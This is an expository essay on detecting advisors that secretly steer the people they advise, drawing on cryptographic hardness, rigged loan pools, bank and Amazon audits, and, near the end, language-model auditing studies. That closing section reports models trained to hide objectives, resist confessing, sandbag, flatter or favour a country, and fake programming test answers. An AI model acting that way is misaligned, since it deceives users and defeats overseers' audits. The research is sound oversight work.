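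In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010), Echenique, Golovin and Wierman prove that if a set of purchases fits any utility maximizer, it also fits one whose utility function is easy to maximize. In *Complexity and economics* (2011), they add that this function is easy to maximize for every budget, including those the shopper never faced. Consistent choices are therefore no evidence that the shopper solved a hard problem.

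The theorem is about shoppers, and it doesn't establish the same result for advisors whose receivers play games. It also shows only that some easy objective fits. An auditor testing a declared objective can't replace it with an easier one, so the auditor still has to ask whether the advisor could have computed the best scheme.

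## When steering cannot be told from honest advice in feasible time

An auditor may only need to tell whether a record came from an honest advisor or a steering one, rather than know the best signalling scheme. In some cases even this may take more computation than is feasible, although the auditor sees every signal the advisor sent and who received it.

### Two ways for records to look alike

Let $X$ be a record from an honest advisor and $Y$ a record from a steering one. A test $A$ reads a record and outputs 1 if it raises an alarm. Its *advantage* is

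$$\bigl|\Pr[A(X)=1]-\Pr[A(Y)=1]\bigr|.$$

The two kinds of record are *statistically indistinguishable* if no test has an advantage above some tiny $\varepsilon$. They are *computationally indistinguishable* if no feasible (polynomial-time) test does. The records of the sales-maximizing seller and the honest advisor with the faulty test meet the stricter, statistical standard because their probabilities are exactly the same.

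An auditor with unlimited computing time can distinguish some advisors that probably no auditor could distinguish in feasible time. Suppose an honest advisor tosses 1,000 coins to decide which of 1,000 receivers get a message. Another advisor picks a secret key of 100 zeros and ones, and a program stretches the key into 1,000 coin tosses. The unlimited auditor could run the program on all $2^{100}$ keys and check whether any of them produces the observed sequence. Honest tosses would match one of these outputs with a probability of at most $2^{-900}$, so this test is almost never wrong. But trying every key would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion keys per second, and cryptographers believe that well-designed programs of this kind leave no practical shortcut. Vadhan's *Pseudorandomness* surveys the theory of objects that look random but are generated with little or no randomness.

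The record already contains enough information to tell steering from honest advice, but the auditor lacks the time to extract it. Collecting more data doesn't help, though it would if the only obstacle were a small statistical difference.

### Bad loans in 100,000 pools

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) applies this idea to a bank that sells claims on loans. The bank has $N$ classes of $C$ similar loans each. It divides them into $M$ pools of $D$ loans, so $MD = NC$, and takes the loans in each pool from different classes. A loan in a good class defaults with probability 1/2, and a loan in a bad class always defaults. Only the bank knows which classes are bad, but everyone can see which loans are in which pool.

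In one example, a million classes of 40 loans fill 100,000 pools of 400 loans each. Each loan pays $1 if it doesn't default. A pool pays its buyer $170 if at most 230 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise. The bank keeps whatever is left.

With no bad classes, a pool has 200 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so only about one pool in 900 fails. If 5,000 classes are bad and the bank fills the pools at random, each pool gets about two bad loans, which has little effect. If the bank instead puts 60 bad loans into one pool, that pool averages 230 defaults and fails about half the time.

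| How the bank places the bad loans | Pools that fail | Buyers' loss due to bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 115 | – |
| At random | 160 | about $8,000 |
| 60 in each of 1,500 pools, the rest at random | 885 | about $131,000 |

If the bank sold the loans without pooling them, the bad ones would cost buyers $100,000. Overloading some pools makes the loss larger, because a failed pool pays nothing even though many of its loans have been repaid. A small shift matters when it is comparable to the chance variation, just as a few hundred votes can swing an election with a million voters.

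Arora and colleagues give the loss for $n$ bad classes, up to constants and logarithmic factors. It is about $n$ if the bank sells the loans directly, $nN/(M\sqrt D)$ if it fills the pools at random, and $n\sqrt{N/M}$ if it overloads as many pools as it can without known methods detecting it. If $N$ is much larger than $M$ but much smaller than $M\sqrt D$, honest, randomly filled pools therefore protect buyers, but overloaded pools leave them worse off than buying the loans directly.

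Most real contracts instead deduct extra defaults from the payment gradually, so the loss can't exceed the value of the bad loans. Overloading still raises the loss from about $nN/(MD)$ to $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$.

### Searching for the overloaded pools

The allocation can be drawn as a network with pools on one side, classes on the other, and a link wherever a pool contains a loan from a class. In the example, each of the 1,500 overloaded pools has 60 links to the 5,000 bad classes, instead of the two expected by chance. These pools and classes, with the links between them, form a *dense subgraph*.

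A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect the tampering without knowing which classes are bad. For every group of 5,000 classes, the buyer would check whether some 1,500 pools draw on that group far too often. A random allocation practically never contains such a pattern, so finding one would be close to proof of tampering. But the buyer would have to check more than $10^{13{,}000}$ groups.

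A buyer with ordinary computers faces the *planted dense subgraph problem*, a relative of the planted clique problem. The task is to tell two kinds of network apart:

- In the honest network, every pool draws $D$ classes at random.
- In the rigged network, someone has secretly chosen a set of classes and a set of $m$ pools. Each of those pools draws $d$ of its classes from the secret set and the other $D-d$ at random.

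Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell these apart when the planted group is large but not too dense. Nobody has proved this assumption, which they base on the failure of the best algorithms known at the time.

The assumption doesn't cover the example, because it requires $(md^2/n)^2$ to be much smaller than $MD^2/N$, and here it is larger. One of the tests Arora and colleagues review counts how often two pools share the same two classes. In an honest allocation of this size, the count is about 64 million, give or take at most about 40,000, and the 1,500 overloaded pools add about 270,000. A buyer could do this count on a computer and would almost certainly notice the excess. Their result concerns what happens as portfolios grow, so it doesn't establish that a particular bank could hide a particular loss.

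Later work also points to a gap between what unlimited search and feasible methods can detect. *Low-degree* tests, which include counts of small patterns like the one above, are a standard benchmark for what is feasible. *Spectral recovery of a planted triangle-dense subgraph* (2026) studies hidden groups with unusually many triangles in a network of $n$ nodes. Unlimited search can partly recover a group whose size is on the order of $\log n$, while low-degree tests fail if the group is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) finds that, in its model, such a gap exists exactly when the hidden pattern is dense enough, in a sense the paper defines.

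Detecting that a group exists can be easier than finding its members, as with planted cliques. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) examines this conjectured gap in difficulty for dense subgraphs with many more than $\sqrt n$ nodes. An auditor facing such a gap might be able to show that an allocation was rigged but not identify which pools were overloaded.

### What the buyers can prove afterwards

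A shorter version of the paper, also called *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, claims that for suitable parameters buyers can't detect the tampering even with what they learn once the loans have been repaid or have defaulted. In the slides for a talk, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora, Barak and colleagues call this "surprising and devastating", because a cheated buyer would have no way to prove the tampering in court.

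The full paper is more cautious. In the example, proof would be easy because all 40 loans in every bad class default, and a good class has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of this. The buyers could therefore identify the bad classes and count how many each pool contains.

To prevent this, Arora and colleagues change the model so that bad classes resemble good ones. The default rate of a good class now ranges from 20 to 80 percent, and that of a bad class from 50 to 80 percent. Bad classes still have a higher average rate, 65 percent compared with 50, but half of the good classes also have rates between 50 and 80 percent. Honest pools also have to fail fairly often, because otherwise almost every failed pool would be overloaded.

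Even then, the hardness of the original problem doesn't imply that the tampering stays hidden. Arora and colleagues need a different assumption about a different random network, and they conclude only that buyers can't find the overloaded group. In that network, a buyer can easily tell that something is wrong by counting each pool's links. The courtroom claim is therefore plausible only if a court would insist on knowing which pools the bank rigged.

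### From loans to advice

The loan example resembles an advisor that sends different messages to many receivers. Suppose a news app shows each of 100,000 readers 400 articles out of a million.

| Loans | News app |
|---|---|
| Class of loans | Article |
| Pool | Reader |
| The pool contains a loan from the class | The app shows the reader the article |
| Bad class | Article that favours one candidate |
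| The pool fails | The reader votes for that candidate |
| Overloaded pools | 1,500 readers who each get 60 of the 5,000 slanted articles |

Every article may be true, and each reader gets only a small share of slanted ones. An auditor who knew who saw which articles but not which ones mattered would have to search for a dense group in the network of readers and articles.

This is only an analogy. A proof that such an app could steer its readers without detection would require three things that the loan model has by construction.

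1. *A random benchmark for honesty.* An honest bank fills its pools at random. An honest app doesn't choose articles at random, because it shows football to football fans, which creates dense groups as well. The proof would have to say exactly how an honest app chooses, and show that the steered record is hard to tell from that.
2. *A payoff from small, correlated shifts.* Bad loans add up, and a pool fails at a sharp threshold. Sixty slanted articles out of 400 would have to affect readers in a similar way.
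3. *Hardness in typical cases.* The search has to be infeasible for most records of the size and density that the app produces. It also has to stay infeasible given everything else the auditor knows. A buyer can't recognize a bad loan in advance, but an auditor can read the articles.

Nobody seems to have proved such a theorem for advice.

### What makes the search easier

Even a little outside knowledge can make the search feasible. Suppose an auditor identifies just 50 of the 5,000 slanted articles. If the app chose at random, only about 20 of the 100,000 readers would see two or more of those 50. If it targeted 1,500 readers, about 200 would. The auditor only has to count these readers to detect the difference, however large the record is.

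Real data often provide such clues through labels that a random network lacks. Articles have authors, dates and sponsors, so an auditor who suspects a particular sponsor can check the readers of its articles directly. But a dense group of readers in real data may also have an innocent explanation, such as membership in the same football club.

Giving the auditor as much computing power as the advisor helps less than one might expect, because planting a pattern is much easier than finding it. Arora and colleagues compare this with multiplying numbers, which is far easier than factoring the result. The bank's advantage over its buyers comes from knowing a secret, not from being better at computing, so buyers with far more computers would still be at a disadvantage. Equal computing power does help when the advisor had to solve the hard problem itself.

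One could also ask the advisor to prove its honesty, but this may be impossible when the allocation is random, since computer scientists believe no simple proof can show that a dense subgraph is absent. Guilt is much easier to prove, because if an employee leaked the list of overloaded pools and bad classes, anyone could confirm the tampering within minutes.

### Designs that leave less to hide

If the auditor or a regulator can set rules in advance, it can avoid the search altogether.

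One option is to change what triggers a loss. Fixing about $\sqrt D$ of $D$ inputs can shift their total. In their slides, Arora and colleagues propose a *tree of majorities* instead, which takes the majority in each group of three inputs, then the majority in each group of three results, and so on. With 729 inputs, fixing 27 and leaving the rest to coin tosses raises the chance of a bad result from 50 to about 85 percent under a simple majority, but to at most 71 percent under the tree. The difference grows with the number of inputs. To have the same effect under the tree, a bank would need a denser pattern, which known algorithms can find. A committee could adopt such a rule for its votes, but nobody can make readers form their opinions that way.

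Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, instead requires the bank to use a published network that provably has no dense subgraph. The bank can still decide which class goes in which position. Buyers only have to check that the bank used the published network.

The networks he uses are *expanders*, in which every small group of classes reaches almost as many different pools as possible. Suppose each class supplies loans to $d$ pools, and any $\ell$ classes together reach at least $(d-\Delta)\ell$ pools. Then at most $\Delta\ell$ links lead to a pool the group has already reached, so at least $(d-2\Delta)\ell$ pools contain exactly one loan from the group. Wherever the bank puts its bad classes, most of the bad loans are therefore in pools with no other bad loan.

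Zuckerman divides the buyers' loss into an unavoidable part, which random placement would also cause, and a part caused by dishonest placement. In the example these are about $8,000 and $123,000. For contracts with gradual losses, he proves that rearranging the bad classes can change the buyers' total by at most a fraction $2\Delta/d$ of the most the bad loans could cost. If $d$ is 40 and $\Delta$ is 2, that is 10 percent. So with 1,000 bad classes, whose loans would have been worth $20,000, the bank could gain at most $2,000 by choosing where to place them.

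This protection works only if the number of bad classes times $d$ is smaller than the number of pools. Otherwise, the bad loans can't all be kept apart. With $d = 40$ and 100,000 pools, 1,000 bad classes need 40,000 separate pools, which is possible, but 5,000 would need 200,000.

Another option is to keep the allocation random and let everyone check how it was made. Arora and colleagues mention that a trusted public authority could supply the random numbers. The bank would publish its allocation program, and any buyer could rerun it with the same numbers and compare the results. Zuckerman notes that if the bank derived its random numbers from the current time, it could try different times, or different names for its loans, until it found a profitable allocation. The bank would therefore have to fix its program and its list of loans before anyone drew the numbers.

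Random allocation can also produce an unfair network by chance. *Sampling Graphs without Forbidden Subgraphs and Unbalanced Expanders with Negligible Error* gives methods for drawing random expanders, and these methods fail with negligible probability.

These designs prevent an advisor from tailoring advice to each receiver. A news app that assigned articles by a fixed network or by public lottery couldn't choose football articles for football fans. The designs suit decisions in which the advisor claims to have no reason to treat receivers differently, such as which of several equally good products each customer sees first.

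### Honesty relative to a list of tests

If some differences are too hard to detect, an auditor can still ask an advisor to pass every test on a stated list. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, make this idea precise for forecasts. Let $\tilde p_i$ be the advisor's forecast for case $i$, and let $o^*_i$ be the real outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\tilde o_i$ be an invented outcome that equals 1 with probability $\tilde p_i$. The forecasts are *outcome indistinguishable* for a list of tests $\mathcal A$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if every test $A$ in the list satisfies

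$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i,o^*_i;\tilde p)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

In words, no test on the list can tell the real outcomes from outcomes made up to match the forecasts.

In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, an event is certain for half of all people and impossible for the other half, but no efficient observer can tell who is in which half. A forecast of 50 percent for everyone is wrong about every person, yet it passes every efficient test.

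The seller in the product example labels 300 good and 300 bad products "50 percent". The seller can separate the good products from the bad ones, but the label passes any list of tests that can't. Now suppose that 200 of these 600 products came from one supplier and only 40 of those are good. The auditor adds a test that outputs 1 if a product comes from this supplier and is good. Across all 1,000 products, the test outputs 1 for 4 percent of the real outcomes and 10 percent of the invented ones. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the seller now fails, so it was honest relative to the original list of tests but not the longer one.

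The loan pools fit the same definition. Since 885 of the 100,000 pools fail, a rating agency could give every pool a 0.9 percent chance of failure and be right on average, even though the true chance for the 1,500 overloaded pools is about 50 percent. If the portfolio were so large that no feasible test could pick out the overloaded pools, this rating would pass every feasible test on individual pools.

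How strong the tests can be depends on what the auditor may see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that checks a program's forecasts of patients' survival, and they distinguish four levels of access:

- *Cases and outcomes only.* *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) uses this version.
- *The forecast for each sampled case as well.* Passing is then essentially equivalent to *multi-calibration*, which means that the forecasts are calibrated within every group on a list, such as the products of each supplier.
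- *Queries.* The board can ask for a forecast for any patient it likes, real or hypothetical.
- *The program's code.*

At the first two levels, if each test is a circuit of size $s$, some forecaster of size about $s/\varepsilon^2$ passes them all, however complicated the real world is. Its forecasts may still be far from the true probabilities.

An auditor that can query the forecaster can use some of its answers to check others that the auditor couldn't work out alone. For example, the forecasts might concern a quantity that is hard to compute for large networks but easy to derive from the answers for slightly smaller ones. The auditor tests forecasts for the smallest networks directly, then uses those forecasts to check the next size up, and continues to the largest. To pass, the forecaster has to get even the largest networks mostly right, although no single test takes long to run. Dwork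 and colleagues offer this result as a scientific reason to give auditors query access to risk-scoring programs instead of only their past forecasts.

The same result limits what an auditor can conclude from a failed test. Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, there are situations in which no efficient forecaster passes every test that an efficient auditor could run with queries. An advisor with no hidden objective might therefore fail because it can't do the computation.

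## Tests run on human advisers, platforms and language models

Researchers who test real advisers for steering often rely on the exclusion principle, checking whether the advice changes with the adviser's own costs or fees. They seldom try to compute the best signalling scheme.

An easier test would compare people who take advice with people who don't. *The supply side of household finance* (Foà, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2015) reviews several such studies, in which investors with an adviser earned less after costs than investors without one. Biased advice would explain the gap, but weaker investors may also be more likely to ask for help, and they might have done even worse alone.

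### A bank's funding costs and its customers' mortgages

Foà and colleagues study how Italian households chose between fixed-rate and adjustable-rate mortgages. A bank that lends at a fixed rate for 20 years loses money if its own borrowing costs rise, so it prefers to sell adjustable loans when long-term funding is expensive. To do so, it can charge more for fixed rates, which customers can see, or talk customers into adjustable ones, which leaves no record.

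Customers have good reason to care about the prices of the two loans, but not about what the bank pays for its funding. Suppose a bank charges one percentage point more for the fixed-rate loan in both spring and autumn, although its long-term funding costs more by autumn. If fewer of its customers choose fixed rates in autumn, while customers of other banks choose as they did before, something other than price has influenced the bank's customers.

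In the paper's model, a household takes an adjustable rate if the extra price of a fixed one, $\varphi$, is more than it would pay to avoid risk. Let $G(\varphi)$ be the share of households for which this is true. A share $\alpha$ of households are naive and rely on the bank, which makes a fixed rate seem $d$ more expensive than it is. The share of all households that take an adjustable rate is then

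$$\alpha\,G(\varphi + d) + (1-\alpha)\,G(\varphi).$$

The auditor can't see $d$, but $d$ depends on the bank's funding. Foà and colleagues therefore estimate

$$x_{ibt} = \beta_1\varphi_{ibt} + \beta_2 z_{ibt} + \beta_3 B_{bt} + f_b + f_t + u_{ibt}.$$

The variable $x_{ibt}$ is 1 if household $i$ takes a fixed rate from bank $b$ in quarter $t$, and 0 if it takes an adjustable one. The household's characteristics are in $z$ and the bank's funding position is in $B$. The term $f_b$ absorbs permanent differences between banks, $f_t$ absorbs changes that affect all banks at once, and $u$ is everything else. If banks don't slant their advice, $\beta_3$ should be zero.

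The test can find no effect even when a bank's advice is biased, if the bank's prices already reflect the bias. Suppose each bank has two kinds of funding cost and sets the extra price of a fixed rate at their average. A bank with costs of 1 and 3 then charges the same as a bank with costs of 3 and 1. If the slant in their advice also follows the average, the two banks slant their advice equally, and their costs predict nothing more about the advice once the auditor has controlled for price. The auditor can detect the slant only if the relative weights of the two costs differ between the slant and the price.

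The data cover 1,662,429 mortgages from 132 banks between 2004 and 2010. Foà and colleagues use three measures of a bank's funding:

- the extra interest it pays to borrow at a fixed rate, which should make it favour adjustable loans;
- whether it has recently sold packages of its loans to investors, which should make it more willing to lend at fixed rates;
- the share of its funding that comes from deposits, which should have the same effect.

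All three measures predict customers' choices in the expected direction. When a bank's extra interest rises by one percentage point, its customers are 2.6 points less likely to take a fixed rate at the same relative price. Typical increases in the other two measures raise that likelihood by just over 3 points each. Price has a much larger effect, with a one-point rise in the relative price of a fixed rate lowering the likelihood by about 35 points.

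The 2.6-point estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, despite the large number of mortgages, because the data contain at most 132 × 28 = 3,696 separate values for banks' funding costs. A bank's funding costs are the same for all its customers in a given quarter.

More convincing evidence comes from quarters in which a bank barely changed the price gap between its two mortgages, which happened about 40 percent of the time. Advice is then its main remaining way to influence customers, so the bank's funding costs should matter more.

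| Borrowers | Quarters | Change in likelihood of a fixed rate when the bank's extra interest rises by one point |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | −2.6 points |
| All | Price gap unchanged | almost −8 points |
| Experienced, with loans above €320,000 | Price gap unchanged | −3.6 points |
| First-time, with loans below €80,000 | Price gap unchanged | −8.5 points |

These quarters also help with a weakness in the data. Foà and colleagues know the rate on the mortgage each household chose, but must estimate the rate it would have paid on the other type. If those estimates are wrong, the measured effect of the bank's funding costs could include part of the effect of the true price. This is less of a concern when the price gap hasn't changed.

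*Rationing* is harder to dismiss. A bank that wanted fewer fixed-rate loans might turn down some of the people who asked for one, without giving any advice. Foà and colleagues reply that rationing would change the mix of borrowers, and they find no sign that borrowers' age, sex, nationality or other recorded characteristics vary with the bank's funding. But those characteristics do little to explain who takes a fixed rate, so a bank could turn away many fixed-rate applicants and its borrowers' recorded characteristics could still stay much the same.

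Foà and colleagues respond to the possibility of advertising in the same way. Their journal version, *The Supply Side of Household Finance* (2019), describes the findings as "nonprice supplier effects", a term that also covers rationing and advertising, and offers a model with distorted advice to explain them.

*The cost of steering in financial markets* (Guiso, Pozzi and colleagues, 2022) estimates that steering by banks costs Italian households an average of 16 percent of their annual mortgage payment, or €960 for a household that pays €6,000 a year. The model assumes that banks steer naive households and estimates how much, so the figure isn't independent evidence that steering occurs. The figure also covers more than advice, because a 2019 working version of the paper counts advertising and hiding product features among the ways banks steer.

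Guiso and colleagues conclude that restricting steering could make households considerably worse off, because steering also gives them information about mortgages. A campaign to teach people about finance would benefit naive households but hurt sophisticated ones.

### Visitors with different portfolios

In the mortgage test, advice is inferred from customers' choices. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, collected advice directly by sending trained visitors to financial advisers. The visitors presented different investment portfolios. Some portfolios had faults that suited the adviser's financial interests, such as buying whatever had recently gone up. Others ran against those interests, including one with a lot of stock in a single company and one with index funds that charged very low fees.

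The portfolios differ in how well they separate an honest adviser from one who wants fees.

| Portfolio the visitor brings | Advice that serves the visitor | Advice that earns the adviser more |
|---|---|---|
| Chases recent returns | Stop chasing | Carry on |
| Too much stock in one company | Sell some and diversify | Sell some and buy the adviser's funds |
| Diversified, with very low fees | Leave it alone | Switch to funds with higher fees |

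An adviser who tells the second visitor to diversify could have either motive. The third visitor is the most useful to an auditor, because there is little to fix and the adviser needs a reason for any switch to a more expensive fund.

Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the mistakes that earned the advisers money. The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even on clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

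One innocent explanation for the encouragement to chase returns is that advisers tell clients what they want to hear. That could not explain the advice to the visitor with index funds, who had given no hint of wanting other investments.

Sincere error is a better explanation. An adviser who believes that skilled managers beat the market will recommend active funds to everyone, with or without a commission. Advisers' own investments offer one way to check, and Canadian records suggest that many advisers invest much as their clients do, at similar expense. If those beliefs are common, the visits are evidence of bad advice but not of a hidden objective. To distinguish sincere error from a hidden objective, an auditor would have to change the adviser's fees and keep the visitor the same.

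The results of an audit of life insurance agents in India are harder to explain as sincere error. Foà and colleagues report that Anagol, Cole and Sarkar found that in 60 to 90 percent of cases, agents on commission recommended expensive products that were strictly worse than an available alternative. Such a product is a bad choice whatever the agent believes about the stock market, though the agent could still be unaware of the alternative.

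Audits with visitors can use small samples, since about 75 visits per portfolio are usually enough to tell a 40 percent rate of bad advice from a 60 percent rate. Their main limitation is that every visitor is a stranger to the adviser, and Foà and colleagues doubt that advisers would treat long-standing clients the same way. They also note that such studies cover only people who ask for advice, while a bank can also slant what it tells customers who never asked.

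### Amazon's own brands

A shopping platform advises its customers by deciding which products they see first. Amazon sells its own brands alongside other companies' brands, so it may gain by ranking its own higher. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023. According to Waldfogel (2024), the Commission claims that Amazon favours its own products over ones it knows to be better.

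Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, asked a panel of shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded their searches, which products appeared and in what order. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar recorded characteristics. The advantage was 30 to 60 percent as large as the one Amazon gives sponsored products, which is substantial because sellers pay for sponsored places.

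The comparison works only if similar-looking products really are similar. Waldfogel objects that a platform's own products may have important qualities that researchers can't observe. Amazon's batteries, for instance, might arrive faster or be returned less often, and an honest ranking would then put them higher. This is the same problem as the faulty test, except that here the auditor may be the one who lacks information about the product.

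Sales can help an auditor judge whether Amazon's own products earned their ranking. Suppose products in fifth place usually get 10 purchases per 1,000 searches, but Amazon's own products in fifth place get only 6. If hidden quality had earned them that position, customers should buy them about as often as anything else there. The shortfall suggests that Amazon ranked them above products customers wanted more. The auditor doesn't need a list of every relevant quality, because customers respond to qualities the auditor can't see.

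This comparison assumes that a neutral ranking would follow sales, which is not obviously what's best for customers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) use a more general definition, in which a ranking is biased if it falls short of the best achievable weighted sum of customers' and sellers' gains. They derive two tests from this definition and compare them in simulations and on data from companies including Amazon and Expedia. A platform that secretly gave sellers' gains far more weight than customers' could still be unbiased on this definition, although it would be steering if it had promised to put customers first.

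The evidence on Amazon is mixed. Researchers who measured how visible each offer was across the whole site, rather than its place in particular searches, found almost no preference for Amazon's own offers. But Amazon's products lost part of their advantage in search results soon after the European Union designated the company a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, which brought it under rules against favouring its own products. The new rules changed Amazon's incentives but not the quality of its products, so by the exclusion principle an honest ranking should not have changed. However, the timing alone can't rule out that some other change to the site in the same months caused the drop.

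### Language models with a planted objective

Researchers can train an objective into a language model, ask someone else to find it, and check that auditor's conclusion against the truth. Nobody can make that check when the auditor is studying a bank or a shop.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it, even where this conflicted with what its developers wanted, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams with different kinds of access then competed to find the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it. With only four teams and one model, it is hard to tell how much each kind of access contributed.

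*AuditBench* repeats the contest on a much larger scale, with 56 models and an AI agent in place of the human teams. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, and several of them resemble the steering in earlier examples:

- withholding information from users who might harm animals;
- subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy;
- steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached;
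- giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, while treating everyone else normally.

Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to resist confessing, using two methods. One used examples of good evasive answers. The other, called KTO, also penalized confessions and worked better. The researchers made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and hiding method, for a total of 56.

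The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. It could talk to the target model at length and then had to submit 10 guesses. A separate model judged whether any was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

Using chat alone, the investigator identified the model's behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. The investigator also identified the models that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts. These models are clearly steering, but a few questions about animals are enough to reveal it.

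### Access to behaviour and access to internals

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator two kinds of tool besides chat. *Black-box* tools change what goes into the model and how it responds. With them, the investigator can write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue, have it write the user's next message instead of a reply, or give it raw text to complete outside any conversation. *White-box* tools read or alter the model's internal activity while it computes an answer.

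| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| One of the three black-box methods, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Answers continued from many different openings | 51.6% |
| Many invented user messages | 53.2% |
| Many completions of raw text | 58.0% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

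The black-box methods in the fourth to sixth rows are the same as in the third, but a helper model writes a large and varied set of inputs and returns all the results. The investigator rarely tried such a range of inputs by itself. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have used raw text completion, it never did.

White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 or 4 points. The tool that pushes models towards honesty made results worse overall because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

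An auditor may still need access to internals. The investigator had to make sense of long, noisy readings, and a better investigator might get more out of them. One target model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this once in 16 attempts. That rose to 8 with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks internal activity down into components that people can often interpret, and to 14 with an *activation oracle*, a second model that describes the activity in words. However, black-box tools did just as well, with 15.

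By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a 2025 contest run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. An advisor that hides an ability can give the same answers as one that lacks it, much like the advisor that never finds the planted cliques. Internal activity is one of the few places where the two might differ.

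The way the researchers planted the behaviour may explain the best results in the table. Raw text completion succeeded on 86.6 and 82.6 percent of attempts against the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Its overall rate of 58.0 percent implies a rate of only about 31 percent against the models that had learned from conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more of them, and few real advisors have a hidden set of documents describing what they do. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

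Sheshadri and colleagues add that training on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. An objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find.

The success rates also don't account for false alarms. Every one of the 56 models had something to find, and the investigator could submit nine wrong guesses with a right one without penalty. If an auditor accused a company of ten hidden objectives and was right about only one, the nine false accusations would weaken the auditor's case.

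### Starting with a suspect

In the first three tests, the researchers started with a suspected motive. Foà and colleagues predicted the direction of three separate effects from what a bank would gain. Mullainathan and colleagues chose portfolios that would bring out an adviser's desire for fees, and Farronato and colleagues compared Amazon's brands with the rest because Amazon profits from them. Starting with a suspected motive makes a test simpler and more powerful, but it limits what the test can find. If an Italian bank had been steering customers towards an insurance company owned by its chairman's brother, the mortgage test would not have detected it.

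Only the language-model audits come close to finding an objective without starting from a specific suspicion. Even in those audits, the investigators knew that someone had planted a behaviour, which an auditor of a commercial model would not know.

The right hypothesis was harder to think of than to confirm. When some models couldn't solve a programming problem, they cheated by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked up components related to the format of programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. When the investigator had Petri's summaries, it asked the target far fewer questions of its own and often tested for self-preservation, a common worry about AI that was unrelated to the planted behaviour.

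Chatting rarely exposed the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers, because the investigator had no reason to claim that it worked for Anthropic. White-box tools didn't help either. But when the investigator made the models write users' messages, the users they wrote said they were Anthropic staff. The investigator then posed as researchers from several AI companies and compared the feedback. On the models with the weaker training against confessing, this worked in 29 of 32 attempts. Comparing the feedback is the same experiment that would expose a seller who treats cautious and easy customers differently, but the investigator first had to discover whom to impersonate.

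All of these tests examine one receiver at a time, so a bank or a model could pass all of them while coordinating its advice across receivers, the way the government does with its three committee members.
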